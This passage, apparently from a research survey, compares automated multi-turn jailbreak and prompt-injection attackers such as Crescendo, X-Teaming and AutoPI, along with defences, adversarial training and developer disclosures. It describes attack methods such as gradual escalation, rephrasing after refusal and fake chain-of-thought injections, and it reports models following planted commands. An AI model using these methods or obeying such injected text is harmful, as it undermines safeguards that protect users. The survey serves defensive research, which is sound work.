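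Increasing the number of categories from seven to ten left diversity almost unchanged at 0.264, and increasing it to 20 reduced diversity to 0.229. With a single attempt, an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for one based on Qwen2.5-3B, but its diversity score was lower, at 0.193 compared with 0.224. The same reward weights may therefore be too weak for a stronger attacker.

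CoFiBreak still depends on seven categories that people fixed in advance. They don't limit what its attacker can write, but a strategy that fits none of them can earn only the content reward. The attacker can write a different conversation for each attempt, but it writes the whole conversation before the target has answered anything.

### Learning to choose from a fixed list

Some attackers trained with reinforcement learning still use a fixed list of strategies. *PsychJail* describes an attacker with 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology. In each turn, it analyses how the target interpreted its previous message, names one of the techniques and writes the next message, which is all the target sees. The reward depends on the whole conversation and favours early success, but the attacker is rewarded for success only if it wrote a proper analysis in every turn.

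This attacker's learned attack policy can cover which technique to use, when to use it and how to word it, but it must pick each technique from a fixed strategy library of 40. It succeeded 87.3% of the time on average against four target models, more than any of the single-turn and multi-turn methods it was compared with. The techniques that finally worked varied by target. One model was vulnerable mainly to storytelling, while another was vulnerable to a broad range of techniques. An attacker that adapts its choices can therefore use a fixed list much more effectively than a loop that tries each technique in turn.

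A longer list of strategies can make it harder to learn which one to use. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose how another model should edit a jailbreak template. The network had five options, such as expanding, shortening or rephrasing the template. The researchers then added five more from earlier jailbreak research, including using several languages and adding expert content. With the same training budget, the network did consistently worse with ten options than with five.

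They suggest that the additional options left the network with too few attempts to learn which ones were worth using. The experiment used small open models and only 20 harmful requests, and an answer counted as a success if it resembled a reference answer and contained no refusal words. The experiment measured success but not variety, so the longer list may still have produced a wider range of attacks.

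## Can one fixed strategy do as well as many?

Crescendo, the escalation attack mentioned earlier, uses one strategy for every request. In the most carefully controlled comparison so far, it did about as well as X-Teaming, which plans many different approaches. This suggests that relying on a predefined strategy does not severely limit an attacker.

### Crescendo and X-Teaming

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, in which the attacker starts with an innocent question related to the goal and escalates in small steps, building on the target's answers. To automate this, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the plan and examples of successful attacks. GPT-4 writes each message after reading the target's latest answer, a summary of the earlier ones and a judge's score. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused question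 from the conversation and GPT-4 rephrases it, up to ten times.

Building on the target's answers can make compliance much more likely. In one test, the researchers used three questions to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from how likely the answer was to begin with "Sure". The estimate was 99.9% when the last question only referred back to the word in the model's previous answer, but below 1% when the question named the word.

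Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo against GPT-4 ten times on each of 50 AdvBench requests. On average, 56.2% of the runs succeeded, and at least one run succeeded for 98% of the requests. For PAIR, also with ten runs per request, the figures were 40.0% and 76%.

In *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a language model first writes up to 50 plans for a request. Each plan specifies who the user claims to be, why they are asking, the general approach and what to cover in each turn. The model writes them in batches of ten, with the earlier batches as input to help it avoid repetition. An attacker model then follows one plan at a time and adapts its messages to the target's answers. If a judge's score drops, another component rewrites the message.

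Rahman and colleagues argue that Crescendo and similar attacks lack the strategic diversity of human red teamers. They report a 94.3% success rate against GPT-4o for their own attack, X-Teaming, and list Crescendo at 46.0%. X-Teaming's plans were also much more varied than those of ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, with an average embedding distance of 0.702 compared with 0.278. The messages X-Teaming sent were less varied than its plans, at 0.466. Rahman and colleagues did not compare X-Teaming's diversity with Crescendo's.

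In another test, increasing the number of plans from 10 to 40 raised X-Teaming's success rate from 70.7% to 97.6% against a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training. But each additional plan is also an additional attempt, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from more variety or more tries.

### Equal budgets and shared judges

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with Qwen2.5-32B as the attacker model for all of them. The attacks were Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door and ActorBreaker, a version of ActorAttack. Each conversation had at most five turns. The generous budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target per request, and the limited budget allowed up to ten. They scored the answers either with each attack's usual judge or by requiring three judges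 to agree.

The table shows the success rates against GPT-4o.

| Attack | Generous budget, usual judge | Limited budget, usual judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
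| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo's success rate falls slightly between the first column and the last, but it rises from fourth place to first because the attacks ranked above it lose more. Foot-In-The-Door loses 69 percentage points when three judges have to agree. Its usual judge gave it more than twice the success rate that Chain of Attack's judge did, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack may overstate that attack's success.

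Sharing judges does not make a comparison completely fair. Chouldechova and colleagues express the success rate that a judge reports, on average, as

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. They give an example with two target models, each of which gives in to half of the attacks. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports success rates of 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of errors on each. They warn that the same thing can happen when one judge scores two attack methods. In *MT-JailBench*, requiring three judges to agree guards against one lenient judge, but all three ran on GPT-4o and may have made some of the same mistakes.

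The next table gives the results for all four targets with the limited budget and three judges.

| Attack | Strategy | Messages | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | fixed | written during the conversation | 67.3% | 18.3% | 63.5% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | new for each request | written during the conversation | 59.8% | 25.2% | 59.1% | 39.0% |
| Chain of Attack | fixed | planned in advance | 44.7% | 11.3% | 40.3% | 34.6% |
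| ActorBreaker | new for each request | planned in advance | 19.5% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 18.9% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | fixed | planned in advance | 17.6% | 7.6% | 28.9% | 22.6% |

Crescendo leads on three targets and X-Teaming on GPT-5. The gaps are only 7 to 12 requests out of 159, so repeating the test might change some of them. Their lead over the other three attacks is more consistent. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the target's answer, while the others plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. Attacks with a fixed strategy appear at both the top and the bottom of the table, so whether an attack adapts seems to matter more than whether its strategy is fixed. The attacks also differ in other ways, but Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when the team replaced its way of writing messages with that of each of the other attacks.

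Under the limited budget, X-Teaming could also try only one plan per request, so the last table compares one strategy with one plan and doesn't test X-Teaming's main advantage, which is having many plans. Under the generous budget, X-Teaming could start again with up to ten plans, while this version of Crescendo retried refused messages but did not start a new conversation after a failed one. With three judges, X-Teaming led on all four targets under this budget, by 37.7% to 19.0% on GPT-5 and 79.3% to 64.8% on Llama 3 70B. Those leads could come from the variety of its plans or from its fresh starts.

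He and colleagues also compared the two attacks on HarmBench, with one attempt per request and a different judge. Crescendo scored higher than X-Teaming against Qwen2.5-7B (64.2% to 46.5%) but lower against Llama 3.1 8B (22.6% to 38.4%). Neither attack is reliably better when each has a single attempt.

### Repeating one strategy or trying many

Zhang and colleagues then tested directly whether an attacker needs more than one strategy. They let X-Teaming and Crescendo each restart up to 15 times, and both attacks used X-Teaming's methods for rewriting messages and deciding when to retry. X-Teaming used a different plan in each run. Crescendo used the same strategy every time, but the researchers increased the randomness of its attacker model's word choice, so its conversations varied.

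Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more gradually and ended with a similar rate. A tester who only wants to know how many harmful requests a model will eventually answer may therefore do about as well by repeating one good adaptive strategy as by planning 15 different ones.

The team also combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's methods for rewriting and retrying. The resulting attack, CrescendoX, still uses one fixed strategy, but it outperformed both on 19 of 21 target models. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 84.3% of requests, compared with 78.6% for Crescendo and 81.8% for X-Teaming. These tests used one judge and allowed up to 20 exchanges. Attacks could not restart, so X-Teaming again had only one plan per request. The results show that a fixed strategy can improve a good deal if the attacker retries more effectively.

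The test with 15 runs is less informative about the range of weaknesses each attack found. Once a run succeeded on a request, the researchers dropped that request from later runs, so an attack got no credit for finding a second way to reach the same goal. Two attackers can therefore end up with similar results even if one could have found several times as many weaknesses.

Suppose one attacker repeats a strategy that succeeds in 30% of runs. Another tries 15 strategies once each in random order, and three of them always succeed while the other 12 never do. Their chances of at least one success on a request are as follows.

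| Runs | One strategy, repeated | 15 different strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 83% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 100% |

The first attacker starts ahead and the second catches up, much as Crescendo and X-Teaming did. But the first can reveal only one weakness, while the second would reveal three if the tester let it finish the list. The *MT-JailBench* results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Crescendo's varied conversations had exposed as many weaknesses as X-Teaming's plans.

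### Which attack is more varied?

Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the attacks were by computing the cosine similarity between messages from different runs on the same request. Higher similarity means less variety.

| Target | Attack | First turn | Average of all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Crescendo | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | X-Teaming | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 0.811 | 0.815 |
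| GPT-4o | X-Teaming | 0.772 | 0.809 |

X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied, but whole conversations were almost equally varied. The team suggests that both attacks drift towards the harmful request as the conversation goes on. Every pair of messages in this comparison also shares an intent, which may make them look similar even when their strategies differ.

Song and colleagues compared the two attacks with and without erasing the intent from the embeddings. Here higher numbers mean more variety.

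| Test set and comparison | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, same intent | 0.221 | 0.267 |
| AdvBench, pooled | 0.408 | 0.383 |
| AdvBench, same intent, intent erased | 0.236 | 0.212 |
| AdvBench, pooled, intent erased | 0.259 | 0.209 |
| HarmBench, same intent | 0.201 | 0.248 |
| HarmBench, pooled | 0.429 | 0.409 |
| HarmBench, same intent, intent erased | 0.290 | 0.296 |
| HarmBench, pooled, intent erased | 0.316 | 0.289 |

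Crescendo leads in five of the eight rows, including three of the four with the intent erased, the rows Song and colleagues recommend. When the intent is left in, X-Teaming leads clearly in the two comparisons of attacks with the same intent. Song and colleagues also limited X-Teaming to three turns per conversation, so the conditions were unequal. Their results give little support to the idea that using one strategy makes Crescendo much less varied, but they don't establish that it is more varied.

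### What a single strategy can miss

Crescendo's strategy is much broader than a single persuasion technique on Zeng and colleagues' list. The attacker has to escalate gradually but can choose the subject of the first question, the steps that follow and the excuse for asking. One conversation could contain an appeal to authority, a fictional setting and a request for a summary, which would be three strategies on a detailed list. Crescendo's success therefore doesn't show that a paraphraser limited to one persuasion technique would do as well if a tester ran it often enough.

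Zeng and colleagues' paraphraser used 40 techniques in single prompts and never succeeded against Claude 2. Crescendo is one adaptive strategy, but when Russinovich and colleagues carried it out by hand against the same model, it worked on all ten tasks they tried, with at most four attempts per task. The comparison is rough because people wrote Crescendo's messages, could edit refused questions, and were after some fairly mild content, such as a rant full of swearing.

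Gradual escalation is much less reliable when the attacker can't adapt. Kumarappan and Mujoo's fixed scripts also escalate gradually, but the script for illegal activities almost never worked against Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker that could read the models' answers might have recovered from some of those failures.

Even adaptive attacks can produce very different results on the same model. The table shows some of the largest differences between Crescendo and X-Teaming in the tests on 21 targets, where each attack had one strategy or plan per request.

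| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% |

A tester who used only X-Teaming under these conditions might conclude that Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost immune to multi-turn attacks. Song and colleagues found a similar gap when they replayed attacks written for other models on Claude Opus 4.6. Within ten attempts, Crescendo succeeded on 40.9% of HarmBench requests and X-Teaming on 20.1%. But a tester who used only Crescendo would have underestimated the vulnerability of Grok 4.1 Fast. Testing still requires more than one attack, even if the first has many plans or a good fixed strategy.

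Two attacks with equal success rates can also expose different numbers of weaknesses. Suppose one attacker gets the library chatbot to reveal the endings of ten novels by asking for a quiz every time. Another gets the same ten endings in five ways, including the quiz, and uses each way for two novels. Both have a success rate of 100%, but the developer learns about one weakness from the first attacker and five from the second. Blocking quizzes would stop all ten of the first attacker's successes but only two of the second's.

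The claim that predefined strategies limit an attacker's success rate is therefore too broad. It doesn't hold for Crescendo, whose one strategy is loose enough for the attacker to adapt after every answer. It is more convincing for attackers that have little freedom in how they carry out their strategies, such as paraphrasers that send single prompts and agents that follow scripts. These tests don't refute the narrower claim that a fixed strategy leaves some kinds of weakness undiscovered, because none of them counted the different weaknesses that Crescendo and X-Teaming found. Song and colleagues counted the distinct strategies in successful attacks by X-Teaming and five other attackers, but did not include Crescendo.

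## Does a defence trained on known strategies hold against new ones?

A defence trained on known strategies holds against some new ones and fails against others, and developers cannot easily tell in advance which. Tests that rely on an attacker with a narrow range of strategies therefore overstate how safe the model is, and the successful attacks that developers collect from that attacker for training leave out whole kinds of attack.

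Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express the first problem as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacker that uses only strategies of class c. If S is the set of classes that a test covers and C is the set of all classes, then

min(R_c for c in S) ≥ min(R_c for c in C).

Suppose the library chatbot withstands 95% of attacks that use false authority, 90% of those that use role play and 40% of those that use a quiz request. If a test leaves out quiz requests, the lowest rate it measures is 90%, although the true lowest rate is 40%.

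Damianakis and Psounis, who study prompt injection, cite a large gap of this kind in Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36% of scenarios. The general attacker could use that technique too, so having more options did not lead it to the model's weakest point.

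A defence can also lower the attack success rate without stopping any strategy from working. *ASPIRE* tested three published defences against prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis report that each removed between 7.3% and 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

### Defences against persuasion

Zeng and colleagues tested seven existing defences against their persuasive prompts. Five of these look for signs of an attack, mostly by deleting, inserting or swapping parts of the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. With these five, the success rate against GPT-4 was 80% to 88%, compared with 92% without a defence. Having a model reword the prompt worked best, but 60% of the requests still succeeded.

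Rewording a prompt can stop an unreadable suffix from working, because the suffix depends on exact characters, but a persuasive appeal usually still works. For example, a user could reword "I'm reviewing this novel and my deadline is tonight" and still make the same appeal to the library chatbot.

The team then designed three defences specifically against persuasion. The simplest adds an instruction telling the target that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The other two reduce each prompt to its core request before the target reads it. One uses GPT-4 to write the summary. The other uses a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them. The training data also includes harmless examples, so that the model does not summarise every prompt as a harmful request.

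The table shows how often attacks still succeeded. The last column gives GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness with a maximum of 10.

| Defence | Persuasion, GPT-4 | PAIR, GPT-4 | Unreadable suffixes, GPT-3.5 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92% | 54% | 86% | 8.97 |
| rewording | 60% | not reported | not reported | 7.99 |
| instruction to resist persuasion | 38% | 14% | 0% | 8.85 |
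| summary by GPT-4 | 46% | 20% | 8% | 6.51 |
| summary by the fine-tuned model | 2% | 6% | 8% | 6.65 |

The fine-tuned summariser nearly eliminated the persuasive attacks, but its training prompts used the same 40 techniques as the test. PAIR is a better test of unfamiliar strategies, and the summariser cut its success rate from 54% to 6%. The summariser probably generalises because it discards whatever surrounds a request, so it doesn't need to recognise the strategy. It also discards much that honest users want the model to read, which would explain why helpfulness fell by more than two points.

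Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion, since defences against persuasion also stopped the suffixes, but there are simpler explanations. Summarising a prompt removes a meaningless suffix whether or not the suffix is persuasive. The added instruction may have worked because the team had created the suffixes on other models, without that instruction in the context, and such suffixes easily stop working when the model or context changes.

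Against a multi-round agent, the summarisers would have to work on the whole conversation instead of a single message.

### Training on one kind of attack

A developer can also train the target to refuse the attacks that red-teaming finds, but this can work unevenly. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, a public safety dataset from the team behind ActorAttack, and list these success rates for three multi-turn attacks.

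| Attack | Original model | After training on SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

The training seems to have helped against Crescendo as well as ActorAttack, so the model learned to do more than recognise one attack. The training did nothing against X-Teaming, which plans a different approach for each attempt. However, the comparison favours X-Teaming because Rahman and colleagues chose its settings, including the number of plans and turns, by testing them on the same fine-tuned model with other requests. A developer who tested only with ActorAttack and Crescendo would still have concluded that the model was much safer than it was.

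Training on a narrow set of attacks can even make a model more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis describe a prompt-injection experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) that added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to a model's training data. The attacks clustered around two templates. An attack family missing from the training data then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. Perhaps the model had learned to treat the two templates as signs of an attack and anything else as safe.

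According to the same account, Anthropic found a similar gap while training Claude Opus 5.5. Early versions trained to recognise malicious instructions in tool outputs became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted.

Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to generate XGuard-Train because varied data was in short supply. The dataset contains about 30,000 multi-turn jailbreaks, based on 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 risk categories, and is about 20 times as large as SafeMTData. They report that models fine-tuned on 14,000 of these dialogues resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on SafeMTData. Across 12 benchmarks, the models also kept their general abilities and their resistance to single-prompt attacks.

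Even the 14,000 dialogues are many times more than SafeMTData contains, and they are probably more varied. The improvement could come from either the larger number of dialogues or their greater variety.

### Rebuilding new attacks from old skills

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, tried to separate the effect of more varied training data from the effect of more data. They hypothesise that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills used in earlier ones. If so, a developer can prepare a model for future attacks by training it on combinations of known skills.

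The researchers collected attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. For each attack, a language model compared the original request with the jailbreak version and listed the skills that explain the difference, each with a name, a definition and an example. This produced 16,901 skills, many of them nearly the same.

The team then compressed the skills by sparse dictionary learning, a method that looks for a small set of building blocks from which it can approximately rebuild every item. In its standard form, each skill j becomes a vector zⱼ, and the method minimises

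Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − Dαⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖αⱼ‖₁.

The columns of D are the building blocks, which the paper calls primitives, and αⱼ lists how much of each primitive goes into skill j. The first sum measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets how strongly.

Suppose the dictionary contains "claim a credential" as (1, 0) and "mention a deadline" as (0, 1). The skill of posing as a reviewer who must file tonight might have the vector (0.8, 0.6). This equals 0.8 times the first entry plus 0.6 times the second, so the dictionary doesn't need a separate entry for it.

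The real dictionary has about 397 primitives, which a language model named and described. Song and colleagues' list of strategy labels also has 397 entries and is probably this dictionary. If so, some of the dictionary's entries describe what the attacker wants rather than how the attacker asks, which is the weakness mentioned earlier.

To test the hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to rebuild the skills in later ones. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that a later skill needed only five to seven primitives on average. The team also scored how well the chosen primitives explained each skill, and the average score rose as they added more early attacks to the dictionary, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. They take this plateau as evidence that attacks are becoming less novel.

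The result is suggestive, but rebuilding a skill after seeing it is much easier than predicting it. There are more than 5 trillion ways to choose six primitives out of 397, before setting any weights. A skill rebuilt from known primitives can still be new, just as a sentence made of dictionary words can express a new idea. A high score would mean less if the same 397 primitives could rebuild ordinary instructions unrelated to jailbreaks about as well.

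### Training on combinations

To test whether the dictionary helps a defender, Dabas and colleagues use a method called Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which rewrites a plain harmful request with several primitives at once. One example combines a request for executable code with a story that establishes authority. The target model then trains on many such mixtures, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses individual published attacks.

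After training with ASCoT, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, both small open models, gave less harmful answers to attacks they had not seen, including multi-turn jailbreaks, and rarely refused harmless requests. One of them resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar rate of needless refusals. The two commercial models in the comparison, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, so the result provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

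The number of skills in the training data mattered as well as the number of examples. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, resistance to unseen attacks improved when the training set covered more skills, even when its size stayed the same and each skill therefore had fewer examples. Training on combinations of more skills also helped against more complex attacks, while training on one skill at a time was not enough.

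This makes it plausible that variety accounts for part of XGuard-Train's improvement over SafeMTData. It also supports distinguishing short lists of strategies from long ones. An attacker that can combine its strategies gains far more from a long list, since the five-technique version of the persuasive paraphraser allows only 10 pairs, while 397 strategies allow 78,606.

### What a long fixed list can find

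Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, an attacker that tests prompt injections from a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For every scenario, a language model writes one injection per sub-technique, then uses a judge's diagnosis to revise those that fail. AutoPI stops at the first success.

In another mode, AutoPI doesn't use the list and keeps rewriting a single starting prompt. Damianakis and Psounis compared both modes with PIMiner, which collects its own library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model.

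| Attacker | Source of strategies | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | fixed list | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI | rewrites of one prompt | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | its own library | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |

The success rates are for roughly equal computing budgets, while the technique counts come from longer runs. Repeating one good approach broke many more scenarios than working through the list, but exposed fewer kinds of weakness. The comparison of Crescendo and X-Teaming did not settle this question. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks claimed some authority, so a defender who trained on them would see very few attacks of any other kind.

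A fixed list therefore gave a wider range here than either attacker that learned its strategies. The measure favours AutoPI, because it counts techniques with the same taxonomy that AutoPI searches. To reduce this bias, Damianakis and Psounis gave the labelling models only the text of each injection, not the name of the attacker that wrote it. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI still used the most techniques, with an average of 22.9, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. When they used embedding distance, which needs no taxonomy, PIMiner matched AutoPI with one embedding model and beat it with another, although AutoPI led on the harder scenarios.

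They did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks, so they have not shown that its wider range produces a better defence.

### Are published attacks a fair sample?

Dabas and colleagues' hypothesis is based on attacks that researchers chose to publish. These probably resemble each other more than attacks in general do, because researchers read one another's papers and reuse one another's lists of strategies. For example, MRJ-Agent's strategies come from Zeng and colleagues' techniques, so a dictionary that contained those techniques would naturally explain MRJ-Agent's attacks. The models that write attacks and the model that extracts skills from them have also learned from much the same text, and the extraction model may describe an unfamiliar idea in familiar terms.

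The test period also lasted only about three months, from the cutoff to November 2024, so an attack published during it may have been in preparation before the cutoff.

New kinds of model also make new attacks possible. OpenAI's GPT-Red found what the company calls a fake chain-of-thought attack, in which a malicious search result imitates the target's private reasoning. The target treats the planted text as its own reasoning and carries out the command it contains. The planted text cites a policy that doesn't exist, which is an old idea. But imitating a model's reasoning is useful mainly against models that reason before they answer, and these had barely appeared when Dabas and colleagues' collection ended. According to OpenAI, other researchers found the same attack independently at about the same time.

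Real attackers also use a different mix of strategies from researchers. Damianakis and Psounis cite their earlier survey, which found that common agent benchmarks cover only two to four of their six classes. Attackers who faced a live defence disguised their text, imitated trusted sources and applied social pressure far more often than the curated collections suggest. Skills from published attacks may therefore be a good starting point for training but a poor guide to what a deployed model will face.

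### Detecting attacks with a taxonomy

A list of strategies can also help a separate model detect attacks. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, in two-hour sessions. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations with a taxonomy of seven families, including impersonation, persuasion, obfuscation and the gradual introduction of harmful material. Most conversations combined several techniques.

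They then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. Without the taxonomy, GPT-5 recognised 60 of them (65.9%). With the taxonomy in its instructions, it recognised 71 (78.0%), including 13 it had previously missed, but it missed two it had previously recognised. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

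The test contained no harmless conversations, so a detector that labelled everything an attack would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation an attack.

GPT-5 was also poor at naming the techniques. On average, it identified 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For more specific techniques, the share rose from 14% to 20%. It evidently detected many attacks without identifying how they worked. This is encouraging for defence against new strategies, since a detector might catch one that has no name. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers had refined the taxonomy using the same conversations.

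### What developers disclose

The leading developers say they want varied attacks, but they publish little that would let outsiders measure the variety. OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red, the most detailed, says the attacker must "not collapse to a single style of attack" and describes such a collapse in early experiments with a single defender. OpenAI then trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks written for one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each. For variety between attempts in the same scenario, however, the paper relies on people reading the attacks ("qualitative inspection") and gives no count of strategies.

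OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In its announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's own message. Fake chain-of-thought attacks now succeed less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 95% against GPT-5.1. The training covered both GPT-Red and the fake chain-of-thought strategy.

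OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on indirect injections that it had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the set. OpenAI chose these sets by difficulty, task or domain. For example, it trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half, and it held back all coding tasks. None of these choices kept a whole strategy out of training, so the results don't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists an unfamiliar one. The closest test of that is a set of attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition, all of which GPT-5.6 withstood. But those attacks are older, and OpenAI notes that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red did not cover.

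GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, under rules that restricted the range of its attacks. OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. It also rejected attacks that did not look like plausible conversations. The second rule probably excludes some ciphers and very long lists of examples, the two techniques that produced nearly all of AutoRISE's successes against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

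Automated red teaming sometimes uncovers new kinds of attack. In a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI says that internal red teaming found a new class of prompt injections, which led the company to retrain the browser's agent and strengthen its other safeguards. Google says that internal and external programmes similarly look for new attack vectors against Workspace and catalogue them. A published catalogue would let outsiders check which strategies a test had covered.

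Damianakis and Psounis report that Google DeepMind rewards the attacker it used for Gemini 4 for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. That is close to the goal of this line of research, but the company has not published its classification of attacks by technique or any coverage figures.

Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about where attacks occur. One of its system cards, the safety reports published with new models, groups tests against adaptive attackers by surface, meaning a place where the model receives untrusted text, such as a coding tool. The card also includes a live bug bounty. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's attack success rates for four surfaces with OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2, which neither separates results by surface nor shows how attack success changes with repeated attempts. It adds that OpenAI's original GPT-5 report disclosed more than 5,000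 hours of testing by over 400 people.

Surfaces, attempts and hours are useful to know, but a test can include every surface and still use only one strategy. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, as Damianakis and Psounis quote it, warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". They recommend that developers report which techniques succeeded, along with the overall success rate. For GPT-5.6, such a report would show whether the remaining 0.05% of failures came from many techniques or mostly from one.
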